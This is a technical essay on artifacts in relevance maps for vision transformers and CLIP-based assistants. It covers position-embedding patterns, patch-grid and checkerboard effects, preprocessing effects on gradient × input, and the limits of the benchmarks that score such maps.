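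The experiment with zeros is the most informative. A transformer gives identical tokens identical outputs, so if all patches are zero, only the position embeddings can make one patch token differ from another. But a blank input is unlike anything in the training data, and all three comparisons rely on visual inspection. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that position embeddings alone can't account for the artifacts.

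To remove the patterns, Yang and colleagues split the output into three parts:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x)\approx F(x)+G(\text{position})+H(x,\text{position})$$

$F$ depends on the image content, $G$ only on the grid cell, and $H$ on both. The method estimates the three parts for one image from 768 random crops, some of them mirrored. An ear in the top left cell of one crop may be in the centre of another, so whatever follows the ear goes into $F$ and whatever stays in the cell goes into $G$. $H$ holds the remainder and is kept small. Because this takes about 100 seconds or more per image, the method also trains a single transformer block on 10,000 images cleaned this way, so that the block can do the cleaning in one step.

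The split assumes that a dog's ear has the same features in every crop. This is only roughly true, because attention mixes in context and a crop may cut off the rest of the dog. Some of what the method removes could be legitimate information about the ear's surroundings.

Position was much less visible in CLIP than in DINOv2. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the features depend on their coordinates, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). DINOv2 scored 0.44 and CLIP 0.11. For the content part of the features alone, the scores were 0.22 and 0.08. Cleaning still helped CLIP a little. When a linear layer labeled every pixel, cleaning raised the overlap with the correct labels (mIoU) from 77.8 to 79.0 on VOC 2012 and from 40.5 to 41.1 on ADE20k. DINOv2 with trained registers also improved, from 83.6 to 84.5 and from 48.2 to 49.3, so registers evidently do not remove all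 the artifacts.

Removing position may not account for all of these gains. In a separate test on DINOv2, fitting $F$ to the crops without $G$ raised the score from 65.4 to 67.8, and adding $G$ raised it to 70.8, so combining many crops alone gave almost half of the improvement. The "CLIP" in these experiments is an open reproduction with extra training as an ImageNet classifier, so it is a rough guide to LLaVA's encoder.

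None of this measures relevance maps, but the connection is simple for gradient × input at the encoder's output. If $g_i$ is the gradient at token $i$, its relevance is

$$R_i = F_i\cdot g_i+G_i\cdot g_i+H_i\cdot g_i$$

The middle term can brighten or darken the same cells in many images. Computing the map from cleaned tokens would remove it, but as with a test-time register, the map would then show relevance in an edited model. Position can also be useful to a model. Yang and colleagues found that their cleaned features predicted boxes around objects no better than the originals until they added a position signal back.

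### Flat regions

Two neighbouring patches of perfectly uniform sky produce the same content vector, so their tokens differ only in their position embeddings. Position patterns should therefore stand out most in such regions. Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ElasticDino* on 1,000 random ImageNet images, only about 10% of which contained a large enough region of nearly constant colour.

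They treated each entry of the token vectors as a small image over the patch grid, called a channel, and computed how sharply its values change from cell to cell. If many channels change in the same places although the image doesn't, the changes probably come from something other than the image. In flat image regions, DINOv2's channels had an average correlation of 0.29 with each other but only 0.11 with the image. Over the whole image, the correlation between channels was 0.18. At the edges of objects, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.17 and 0.15, as expected if the features follow real boundaries there. DINOv3 gave similar results, with 0.30 and 0.12 in flat regions.

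This is good evidence that the encoder's features have their own structure in flat regions, but weaker evidence that position embeddings cause it. High-norm tokens also form in such regions, and Mizrahi and colleagues attribute a large part of the variation to the global information stored there. The two causes may be connected, because if the patches of a blank sky are identical, only the position embedding can determine which of them becomes an outlier.

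Mizrahi and colleagues' correction weakens the artifacts by moving features so that they line up with the image, but it doesn't erase the position information. A small network could still recover the coordinates from the corrected features.

### How much position remains in CLIP's tokens

In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each patch's coordinates from its output token. They used 100 microscope images of materials, which look much the same everywhere, so that a probe couldn't rely on cues like the sky being at the top. They fitted a linear probe to about 2.5% of the patches in an image and tested it on the rest. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average position, and a negative value means worse than that guess.

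| Encoder | Position embedding | Microscope images | Textures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Learned | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| DeiT-B | Learned | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| EVA-02-B | Rotary | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| DINOv2-S | Learned | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3-S+ | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Encoders that learn from images alone retain far more position information than those trained with labels or captions. This and the earlier score of 0.11 suggest that fixed position patterns are a smaller problem for an assistant with a CLIP encoder than the pictures from DINOv2 imply. However, the probes used the encoder's final output, while LLaVA takes its tokens from one block earlier.

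Yang and colleagues' cleaning block reduced DINOv2's score only from 0.86 to 0.80, and zeroing the four most position-dependent channels reduced it to 0.84. The cleaned features had a weaker left-to-right gradient but a stronger vertical one. A map made from them may therefore look smoother but still favour parts of the grid.

An assistant's language model can also receive the position signal. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed the same content at different locations on a background and compared its representations in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open assistant. The representations became more similar in later layers of the vision encoder, but differences due to position remained clear. In the language model, differences between locations appeared only in the later layers. An assistant needs a position signal to answer questions about left and right, so its presence alone doesn't indicate a fault.

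### Relevance that no pixel can carry

The second effect would occur even if the encoder's output contained no fixed pattern at all. Suppose the model consists only of the patch embedding and a linear readout $w$, so that

$$z=Ep+e,\qquad s=w\cdot z=w\cdot(Ep)+w\cdot e$$

where $p$ is the patch and $e$ its position embedding. Let the content part $w\cdot(Ep)$ be 2 and the position part $w\cdot e$ be 1, so that the score is 3. A token-level map read after the addition assigns 3 to the patch. To get a pixel-level map, gradient × input multiplies each pixel by its derivative, $(E^\top w)_k$, and

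$$\sum_k p_k\,(E^\top w)_k = w\cdot(Ep)=2$$

The pixels therefore account for 2 of the 3 units. The position embedding contributed the third, which no change to the pixels can affect, so its absence isn't an error.

A flat patch might have a content part of 0.1 and a position part of 0.9. It looks bright in the token-level map, which assigns it the full unit of relevance. The pixel-level map distributes only the content part, 0.1, over 14 × 14 pixels, so the patch looks almost empty. A patch with a content part of 0.9 and a position part of 0.1 would look the same in the token-level map, although nearly all of its relevance comes from the image. Comparing the two maps shows how much of a bright patch's relevance comes from its pixels.

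Position relevance can also be negative. If the content part is 2 and the position part is −1, the score is 1 but the pixel map sums to 2. Scaling the map to sum to the score would then hide the negative contribution from position.

CLIP normalises the sum of the content and position parts before the first block, which complicates the split. LayerNorm's mean separates into the mean of each part, but its standard deviation doesn't, and both parts are divided by it. Take a token with two entries, where the content part is $(1,-1)$ and the position part is $(3,-3)$. The sum is $(4,-4)$, its standard deviation is 4, and the first output is 1. If the standard deviation is held constant, 0.25 of this output comes from the content and 0.75 from the position.

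If the contrast of the patch doubles, the content part becomes $(2,-2)$ and the sum $(5,-5)$. The first output is still 1, but the content now receives 0.4 and the position 0.6. The position share has fallen although neither the embedding nor the output has changed. For CLIP, one therefore has to measure the position share for each image instead of computing it once per grid cell and subtracting it from every map. The measurement also needs a rule that handles the normalisation, because plain gradients would give the two parts relevance that cancels out.

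### Giving position its own relevance

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, object that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored position altogether. Their proof that this breaks conservation is short. Relevance that reaches the first block belongs to the sum of content and position, so

$$\sum_i R(z_i)=\sum_i R(Ep_i)+\sum_i R(e_i)$$

Leaving out the second sum changes the total unless that sum is zero. The proof applies to maps that trace relevance back through the addition. A token-level map that stops at the output of the addition keeps the whole total but attributes the position part to the patch.

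For learned embeddings, the remedy is the basic LRP rule, applied to each entry of the vectors:

$$R(e_i)=e_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{Ep_i+e_i+\varepsilon}$$

Fixed embeddings made of sines and cosines follow the same rule. If the 3 units from the earlier example reach a single entry with a content value of 2 and a position value of 1, the rule assigns 1 of them to the position embedding.

Bakish and colleagues tested the rule on three sizes of the image classifier DeiT. Position accounted for 9% to 22% of the total relevance, which is too much to ignore, though the share may differ in CLIP. They then added position relevance to the AttnLRP map and ran deletion tests, removing either the least or the most relevant pixels first. In the table, each arrow points from AttnLRP to the map with position relevance added, and the deletion scores are for the model's predicted class.

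| Model | Position's share of relevance | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with object mask (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Tiny | 16.75% | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 52.9 → 55.9 |
| DeiT Small | 22.39% | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| DeiT Base | 9.22% | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 50.1 → 51.4 |

The new maps are consistently better at identifying pixels the model doesn't need, but the results are mixed for the pixels that matter most. When the researchers repeated the test for the target class, the results for the Base model also got worse, so AttnLRP did better in three of the six comparisons of this kind.

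The researchers also drew maps from position relevance alone. In their examples of a snake, a bird and a shark, these maps cover the whole animal more evenly than AttnLRP's maps, which highlight a few patches. The researchers conclude that position relevance captures structure and broader regions, though for vision models they support this only with pictures.

### Evidence or location bias

A map of position relevance can outline a snake even though the position embeddings are the same in every image. This is because the factor $R(z_i)$ in the rule depends on the image, and each position embedding receives a share of whatever relevance arrives at its token. If the tokens on the snake receive the most relevance, their position embeddings will tend to receive the most too.

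Suppose all patches had the same embedding $\bar e$. This vector would contain no information about position, yet the rule would still assign it relevance, and the resulting map could still outline the snake. An outline of the object therefore doesn't show that the model used the object's location. One could check this by writing each embedding as

$$e_i=\bar e+(e_i-\bar e)$$

where $\bar e$ is now the average over all grid cells, and computing the relevance of the two terms separately. Only the second term differs between places. If most of the relevance goes to the first, "position relevance" is largely the relevance of a constant.

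The better scores aren't conclusive either, because photographs tend to show their subject in the middle. Nishankar and colleagues found that the same bright central blob, used for every image, scores almost perfectly on the test of whether the brightest pixel is on the object, at least on datasets of large, centred objects. The blob also beats most real attribution methods in average precision. If position relevance favours the centre even slightly, it will improve the overlap with the object and rank the border pixels last, and deleting those does little harm. This would fit the DeiT results, which improved most reliably when the least relevant pixels were deleted first. A fairer comparison would add to each AttnLRP map the average position map of other images. If that helps just as much, the gain comes from a location bias and has little to do with the image being explained.

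In other cases position relevance is real evidence. If the question is whether the cat is on the left or the right, the answer has to depend on where the cat's patches are, so a map without position relevance leaves out part of the reason. Bakish and colleagues expect position relevance to be larger for objects with a usual place, such as boats on water and planes in the sky. These cases are harder to judge. A model that recognises a plane more readily near the top of the photograph does use position, but a user who sees the sky highlighted would probably think the model was responding to something visible there.

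It seems best to leave position relevance out of a pixel-level map and report it alongside, either as one total or as a separate token-level map. Adding it to the pixel-level map would require spreading the flat patch's 0.9 over 196 pixels that did not contribute to it.

### Embeddings resized to a new grid

A learned set of position embeddings fits only one grid size. If CLIP ViT-L/14 was trained at 224 pixels, it has 16 × 16 embeddings, but running it at 336 pixels requires 24 × 24. Software usually interpolates the learned embeddings to fill the new grid. LLaVA-1.5's encoder doesn't need this at 336 pixels because it had extra training at that size, but the mismatch returns when someone runs an encoder at a size it wasn't trained on.

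Interpolation changes the length of the embeddings as well as their direction. When a row of 16 cells is resized to 24, every third new cell lies exactly halfway between two old ones, and the others lie a sixth of an old cell from the nearest one. Suppose neighbouring embeddings have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. With linear interpolation, the vectors at the halfway points have length 0.87 and the others have length 0.93. This makes the position part of the tokens slightly weaker in every third column and row, so the position relevance could show a faint grid with the same spacing. The bicubic interpolation that Yang and colleagues used gives different lengths but the same spacing.

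Attribution rules can't correct this, since they treat the resized vectors like any others. A simple check is to compare maps at the new resolution and the training resolution, where a grid caused by interpolation should be absent. Yang and colleagues denoised a CLIP model at 512 pixels although its training resolution was 384, so interpolation may have produced some of the patterns they removed.

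### Rotary embeddings

Many newer encoders add no position vector to the tokens. Rotary embeddings instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, in every attention layer. If $\rho_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the attention score is

$$(\rho_i q_i)^\top(\rho_j k_j)=q_i^\top\,\rho_{j-i}\,k_j$$

and depends on the two positions only through their difference. In the 2-of-3 example, there is no longer a position term at the input to take the third unit. Position still influences the answer, but it does so by changing which tokens attend to each other.

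The amount of relevance position receives now depends almost entirely on the rule. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an input and give it half of the relevance that arrives at the rotated query and key. If these receive 10 and 6 units, the rotation gets 8. Nishankar and colleagues treat the rotation as a fixed linear map, which passes on all 16 units. Their full method also treats attention weights as constant, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys, and the position share is zero whether or not the model used position.

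Both choices are defensible because a rotation matrix resembles an ordinary weight matrix, to which LRP never assigns relevance, but also differs between tokens, as an input does. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rotary rules conserve relevance, but their final map keeps only the positive contributions from each layer, so its values no longer sum to the logit.

Rotary scores contain only relative positions, but DINOv3 shows that this doesn't guarantee fewer fixed patterns in the output. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that position in DINOv2 was spread over many channels at the start. It became less visible in individual channels later, although all the channels together predicted it about equally well throughout. In DINOv3, the channels became more position-dependent with depth, presumably because every layer applies the rotation again. *AutoRASOR* (2026) reports the same increase,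 averaged over 45 microscope images. *INSID3* (2026) compared a marked point in one image with all the patches of another and found that DINOv3 responded strongly at the same absolute position, even where the content didn't match, while DINOv2 did so much less.

Pawlowsky and colleagues confirmed with a toy model that rotary embeddings can encode absolute position. A single attention layer received the same random 32 × 32 input throughout training and had to output each cell's coordinates. It succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary embeddings, but failed without any embedding and with ALiBi, which only lowers the attention between distant tokens. Rotary embeddings may succeed because of the image border, since a token in the top left corner has neighbours only to its right and below.

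Fine-tuning DINOv2 with ALiBi in place of its learned embeddings reduced the position score on microscope images from 0.86 to −0.06 and left segmentation results about the same. The new encoder did worse on large objects at high resolution, where its features followed local colour and texture. Replacing the embeddings is currently the most thorough way to remove the pattern, but it produces a different encoder.

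EVA-02 also has rotary embeddings, but its score was only 0.09. The type of embedding therefore doesn't determine how much position information remains, and training probably matters more. Yang and colleagues still saw artifacts in EVA-02 that resembled those in CLIP, the model whose features it learned. An encoder can apparently acquire such patterns this way even if its position embeddings are of a different kind.

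## The patch grid: resolution limits, block edges and checkerboard patterns

Relevance can reach the pixels only through the patch embedding, whatever kind of position embedding the encoder has. This last backward step is a single matrix multiplication, so one can calculate exactly what it adds to a map.

### From a token's gradient to its pixels

The pixels of patch $i$ affect the answer only through the token $z_i=E\,p_i+e_i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient at that token, the chain rule gives

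$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_i}=E^\top g_i=\sum_c g_{ic}\,f_c$$

Here $f_c$, usually called a filter, is row $c$ of the matrix $E$. It has one weight for each value in the patch, so it can be displayed as a 14 × 14 pixel colour image. The gradient over a patch is always a weighted sum of these filters, and the later layers affect only the coefficients $g_{ic}$, one for each channel (entry) of the token. The basic LRP rule has the same form, but replaces $g_{ic}$ with the channel's relevance divided by its value. Both methods then multiply the result by the pixel values.

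Because patches don't overlap, nothing makes the mixture in one patch continue smoothly into the next. Suppose a patch has only four pixels in a row and the encoder has a single filter with the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. If two neighbouring patches both have a token gradient of 1, the pixel gradients are

$$1,\;2,\;3,\;4,\;1,\;2,\;3,\;4$$

The gradient drops from 4 to 1 at the border between the two patches, although both matter equally. If all eight pixels have the same brightness, the relevance map shows an edge there that isn't in the image.

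The example also shows why the pattern repeats. Every patch uses the same $E$, so whatever the token gradients have in common produces the same picture in each patch. Let $\bar g$ be their average over the 576 patches. Then

$$E^\top g_i=E^\top\bar g+E^\top(g_i-\bar g)$$

and the first term repeats every 14 pixels across the whole image. To see how strong it is in a particular map, one can cut the pixel gradient into patches and average them.

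### Evidence for the repeating pattern

Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, summed the pixel gradients of 1,000 photographs so that differences in content would largely cancel out, and did the same with 1,000 images of random noise. The sums for vision transformers consistently showed a regular grid, with larger gradients near the centre of each patch than near its edges. They attribute the grid to the shared patch embedding. Sharing explains why the pattern repeats, but the larger gradients near the centres also require filters with more weight in the middle.

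They then tested whether the models really react more to the centre of a patch. They trained in a backdoor, so that a small mark would make the model give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. In ten trials with different patches, a white square triggered the backdoor more often at the centre of a patch than at its edge. The grid therefore reflects a real difference in sensitivity, not a mistake in the gradient calculation. It still counts as an artifact in a relevance map because it comes from the architecture, not the photograph.

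Weight sharing also seems to matter in an experiment from *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), which used vision transformers trained with separate embedding weights for each patch position. Adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes designed to alter the prediction, contained less fine, rapidly changing structure for these models than for ordinary vision transformers. Such perturbations typically depend on the pixel gradient, so the result fits the formula, but the models were trained on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and the researchers didn't measure relevance maps.

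Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, saw the grid in a different kind of map, which shows how the pixels of a training image influence a later prediction. It appeared consistently with ViT-B/16, even though they averaged each map over 20 noisy copies of the image. They conclude that the patch size limits the resolution and note that values often look uniform within a patch. The formula doesn't require uniform values, since the filters can differ from pixel to pixel. *DAVE* (2026) also names the patch embedding as a common source of structured artifacts, and says these lead many attribution methods to stay at the patch level.

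### How much detail a patch can contain

The number of filters limits which patterns the gradient can form within a patch. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, each patch has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), but the gradient is a mixture of only 768 filters, one per channel. It can vary in at most 768 independent ways, a quarter of what the patch allows, so most patterns can't occur. Projecting a random pattern onto the patterns the filters can form would remove, on average, three quarters of its squared length.

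The gradient is correct despite this limit. The patterns that can't occur correspond to changes in the patch that leave its token exactly the same. These changes can't affect the model's output, so the gradient along them should be zero.

Encoders with smaller patches don't have this limit. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values (*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, 2021), and ViT-B/16 also has 768 channels. LLaVA's ViT-L/14 has 588 values per patch and 1,024 channels.

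The filters may still favour some patterns. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, found that the main components of the model's filters look like building blocks for a simplified description of the fine structure in a patch. If $E$ amplifies one component ten times as much as another, and the token gradient contains equal amounts of both, the first will be ten times as strong in the pixel gradient. The singular values of $E$ show how uneven this amplification is in a given encoder.

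Even where every pattern is possible, fine detail in the map may not be evidence that the model used detail at that scale. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which brings the photograph's texture into the map. If the gradient is 0.5 at every pixel of a patch, the model responds only to the patch's overall brightness, but the relevance is half of each pixel value, so the map shows a faint copy of the photograph. In a patch of fur, the map shows individual hairs even though the model doesn't respond to them individually. Inspecting the gradient before the multiplication shows whether the detail comes from the model or the image.

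### Blocks, grids and checkerboards

Three regular patterns look similar in a relevance map but have different causes. The spacings in the table are for LLaVA's encoder at 336 pixels, except for the checkerboard, which that encoder doesn't produce.

| Pattern | Cause | Spacing | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks or smooth blobs | Software enlarges a map with one value per patch | 14 pixels per cell | Showing the map at its original 24 × 24 size removes the pattern |
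| Periodic grid | All patches share the same filters | Repeats every 14 pixels | The average over all patches has a clear structure |
| Checkerboard | A convolution moves in steps of two and treats neighbouring positions differently | Repeats every 2 positions of the layer | It appears in the gradients of convolutional networks at layers with such steps |

A frequency analysis can help identify block edges and checkerboard patterns. A pattern that repeats every 14 pixels consists of waves with 24, 48, 72 and so on up to 168 cycles across the map's 336-pixel width. A pure two-pixel checkerboard has only the 168-cycle wave.

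The grid and the checkerboard are related because the patch embedding is a convolution with a stride of 14 pixels. *Walrus* (2025), which presents a model for simulating physical processes, describes a similar problem in the forward direction. It proves that reducing a signal to patches and expanding it again adds frequencies that distort the result, and this often leaves a grid in long simulations.

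### Checkerboards in convolutional networks

A convolution slides a small filter over the image. Suppose a filter with the weights 1, 1 and 1 moves along a row in steps of two, so that its positions overlap by one pixel. Every other pixel then contributes to two outputs, and the pixels in between contribute to one. If all outputs matter equally, the gradients along the row alternate between 1 and 2. When a 3 × 3 filter moves across an image in the same way, each pixel contributes to one, two or four outputs.

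In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. They computed maps at hidden layers, where the checkerboard was strong. The maps at the pixels were smooth in their ResNet34 examples. They tried three corrections:

- The backward correction changes only the gradient. At each convolution with a step of two, it shifts the gradient by zero or one position in each direction and averages the four results.
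- The forward correction runs each of these convolutions on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, so it changes the model's predictions.
- The trained replacement swaps each of these convolutions for two ordinary ones with a smooth reduction in size between them, and trains them to reproduce the original outputs.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the results for DeepLift, which compares each activation with its value for a blank image. Total variation measures how much neighbouring map values differ. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The last three columns show changes relative to the original network.

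| Correction | ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | ResNet50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | Total variation | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | Unchanged | Unchanged | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward | 53.25% | 73.00% | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |
| Trained replacement | 73.12% | 76.05% | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |

The forward correction gives the smoothest maps, but it changes the model being explained, and the changed ResNet34 is much less accurate. The other two corrections improve insertion scores slightly and make deletion scores clearly worse. Herdt and colleagues suspect that the original network relies on some positions more than others because of its steps of two. If so, part of the checkerboard is accurate, and smoothing it away hides which positions the network is most sensitive to. They recommend trying the backward correction first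 because it needs no training.

CLIP also comes with ResNet encoders, where checkerboard patterns depend partly on how the network reduces its resolution. If it averages each 2 × 2 block, all four positions receive the same gradient, so that step adds no checkerboard. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a block, sends the whole gradient to a single position. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies max-pooling as a main source of fine-grained noise in the gradients of ResNet50, though its experiments used ResNets other than CLIP's. This noise is less regular than a checkerboard because the largest value can be anywhere in the block.

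The backward correction doesn't transfer well to a vision transformer. To cover every position in a patch, it would have to average over 14 × 14 = 196 shifts instead of four. This would remove the repeating grid completely, because any 14 neighbouring pixels contain one full repetition. But it would also blur the map over a patch-sized area, removing most of the detail that a pixel-level map is supposed to add. Shifting the image and rerunning the encoder instead is a different operation, because it changes the contents of the patches.

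### What one cell covers in the photograph

Suppose a square photograph is 1,344 pixels wide. Resizing it to 336 pixels shrinks each side by a factor of four, so each 14 × 14-pixel cell covers 56 × 56 pixels of the original.

A distant road sign that is 40 pixels wide in the original photograph is 10 pixels wide after resizing and could fit into one cell. If it lies where four cells meet, its relevance is spread over all four. Those cells cover 112 × 112 pixels of the original, nearly eight times the area of the sign. A token-level map may correctly mark all four without showing whether the model used the sign, the post or the tree behind it.

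Small text is harder still, because letters that were 20 pixels tall and 12 wide become 5 × 3 pixels. One cell covers between four and five of them, so a bright cell can't show which letter mattered. A pixel-level map has enough pixels to mark a single letter, but a stroke that was two pixels wide in the photograph is only half a pixel wide after resizing. The difference between a 3 and an 8 may be lost before the encoder receives the image. If the assistant still gives the right number, it may have guessed or inferred it from the surroundings, so relevance on the sign doesn't prove that it read the digits.

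Displaying the map over the resized image helps, because a viewer who sees sharp letters under the highlighted area of the original photograph may assume that the letters were also sharp in the model's input.

The position of the grid can also affect what information the model can use. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) asked vision-language models to count the cells in grids of coloured squares. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever the squares were sized so that their boundaries lined up with patch boundaries. A patch of a single colour contains no boundary, so the model can find the boundary only by comparing tokens. Relevance for such a boundary would have to appear on the patches beside it, since the boundary contains no pixels.

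### Coarse maps with high scores

Standard localisation tests may not penalise coarse maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods included Grad-CAM, which sums the channels of a late layer, weighted by their average gradients. In Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, the last layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so the software enlarges each side of the map 32 times to reach 224 pixels. The square blocks in the resulting maps coincide with these positions.

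Two tests led to very different assessments of the maps. One checks whether the brightest pixel lies in a rectangle around the object, and the other measures the share of the map's total brightness that lies within the object's exact outline.

| Network | Positions in the map | Grad-CAM: brightest pixel in rectangle | Grad-CAM: share within outline | Gradient × input: brightest pixel in rectangle | Gradient × input: share within outline |
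|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 7 × 7 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| MaxViT-S | 7 × 7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 7 × 7 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Random choice | – | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The number of positions applies only to Grad-CAM. On Swin-B and MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM gets a perfect score in the rectangle test but places only 51% and 60% of its brightness on the object. The rectangles are large and usually near the centre, so even a randomly chosen pixel falls inside 61% of the time.

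The grid alone could account for much of the brightness outside the outline. The objects cover 18% of the image on average, which corresponds to a square about 96 pixels wide. If such a square starts halfway through a 32-pixel cell, it touches 4 × 4 cells, which cover 128 × 128 pixels. If a map makes those 16 cells equally bright, only 56% of its brightness is on the object, even though every bright cell contains part of it. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the network used the background for half of its decision.

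Finer resolution alone doesn't solve the problem. Gradient × input scored much lower than Grad-CAM in all four networks, and in MaxViT-S its brightest pixel was in the rectangle less often than a randomly chosen pixel would be. When Nishankar and colleagues scored methods against the exact outlines, none placed more than 60% of its brightness on the object.

These networks differ from CLIP, and LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid is much finer. But CLIP's ViT-B/32 also uses a 7 × 7 grid of patches at 224-pixel input resolution, so its token-level maps have the same resolution limit.

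### Pixels with the average colour

Gradient × input also gives zero relevance to average colour values. Before an image enters the encoder, software subtracts the training images' average from each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation. For the red channel, the usual ImageNet values are 0.485 and 0.229, on a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 0.485 becomes zero, and so does its relevance, however large the gradient is. An object whose colour matches the average in all three channels is invisible in the map, even if the answer depends on it.

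Suppose the gradient with respect to the normalised red value is 2. A white pixel has a normalised value of (1 − 0.485)/0.229 = 2.25, so its relevance is 2 × 2.25 = 4.5. A black pixel has a normalised value of −2.12, so its relevance is 2 × −2.12 = −4.2. The same gradient therefore makes bright pixels look like evidence for the answer and dark pixels like evidence against it.

The result also depends on where the software performs the normalisation. Building it into the patch embedding instead lets the model accept red values from 0 to 1 without changing its outputs. The table shows the relevance for both versions.

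| Pixel | Normalisation before the model | Normalisation inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| Average red value | 0 | 4.2 |
| Black | −4.2 | 0 |

In the second version, a constant of −4.2 per pixel accounts for the difference. The black pixel is now the one without relevance. Neither version is more correct, so a dark area in such a map can be an artifact of the preprocessing. The basic LRP rule has the same problem because it also multiplies by the pixel value.

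LRP's flat rule avoids it by ignoring both the pixel values and the weights. It divides the relevance $R_j$ of each output equally among the inputs connected to it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{R_j}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of inputs connected to output $j$. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, apply it to the first layer so that the map doesn't depend on the normalisation and is easier to read. They say that this costs little accuracy in the map. Their models are convolutional, and a first layer with small, overlapping filters spreads relevance over only a few neighbouring pixels.

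In a vision transformer, the flat rule removes all detail within each patch. Every channel of a token is connected to all 588 values of its patch, so each value gets 1/588 of the token's relevance and each pixel gets 1/196. The map therefore has a value for every pixel but only token-level detail, which appears as sharp-edged squares. The rule also spreads the position embedding's relevance over the pixels unless the software separates it first.

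For an assistant with a CLIP encoder, the flat rule is therefore a safe way to show which patches mattered, but it can't show which details inside them mattered. One can look for those details in the gradient without multiplying it by the pixels. This gradient doesn't vanish at the average colour, but it no longer divides the logit among the pixels.

### Smaller patches, larger inputs and convolutional stems

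Smaller patches and larger inputs both make the grid finer, but only larger inputs preserve more of the photograph. With the 1,344-pixel photograph, the options compare as follows:

| Encoder input | Patch size | Patch tokens | Width of a cell in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 14 pixels | 256 | 84 pixels |
| 336 pixels | 14 pixels | 576 | 56 pixels |
| 336 pixels | 7 pixels | 2,304 | 28 pixels |
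| 672 pixels | 14 pixels | 2,304 | 28 pixels |

Halving the patch size and doubling the input width lead to equally wide cells, but the 20-pixel letter is 5 pixels tall with smaller patches and 10 pixels tall in the larger input. Both options quadruple the number of tokens and make attention compare 16 times as many pairs. Smaller patches need a new patch embedding and more training, while a larger input can use the old embedding but needs resized position embeddings, which can add another pattern.

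The pattern still repeats every 7 pixels with 7-pixel patches, and every 14 pixels of the larger image with a 672-pixel input.

Some assistants cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately. Four rows of four tiles would cover the 1,344-pixel photograph without shrinking it, and each cell would be 14 original pixels wide. But patches on either side of a tile border can't exchange information inside the encoder, so the map may also change abruptly every 336 pixels.

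A convolutional stem replaces the single patch embedding with several small convolutions. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists early convolutions and overlapping tokens among the designs that reduce local artifacts. Based on the formula at the start of this section, this is probably because when neighbouring tokens share pixels, the gradients near a border sum contributions from both, which reduces the jump. But a stem usually halves the resolution several times, and these steps can introduce checkerboards.

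The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that convolutions help. With gradient × input, 46% of the brightness was on the object in MobileViT-v2, which combines convolutions with attention, and 44% in ResNet50, compared with 31% in ViT-B/16. These networks differ in far more than their first layers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a convolutional stem would help. A fairer test would be to train two otherwise identical encoders, one with a patch embedding and one with a convolutional stem, and measure both the repeating pattern and the share of relevance on the object.

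## Averaging maps over small image changes

The repeating grid comes from the encoder, so it stays in place when the image shifts, whereas the evidence a map marks should shift with the image. If a map marks a dog's ear and we shift the image five pixels to the right, the new map should mark the ear five pixels further right. We can therefore compute maps for several altered copies of an image, realign each map with the original, and average them. Averaging preserves the marks on the ear, which line up across the realigned maps, and weakens the grid, which falls on different pixels in each one.

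In the example of four-pixel patches with gradients 1, 2, 3 and 4, suppose we shift the image by zero, one, two and three pixels and the token gradients stay at 1. Each image pixel then occupies every patch position once, so its average gradient is 2.5 and the false edge at the patch border disappears. A real difference between two neighbouring pixels remains, because moving the maps back puts it in the same place each time. Averaging shifted copies of a single gradient map would blur that difference too.

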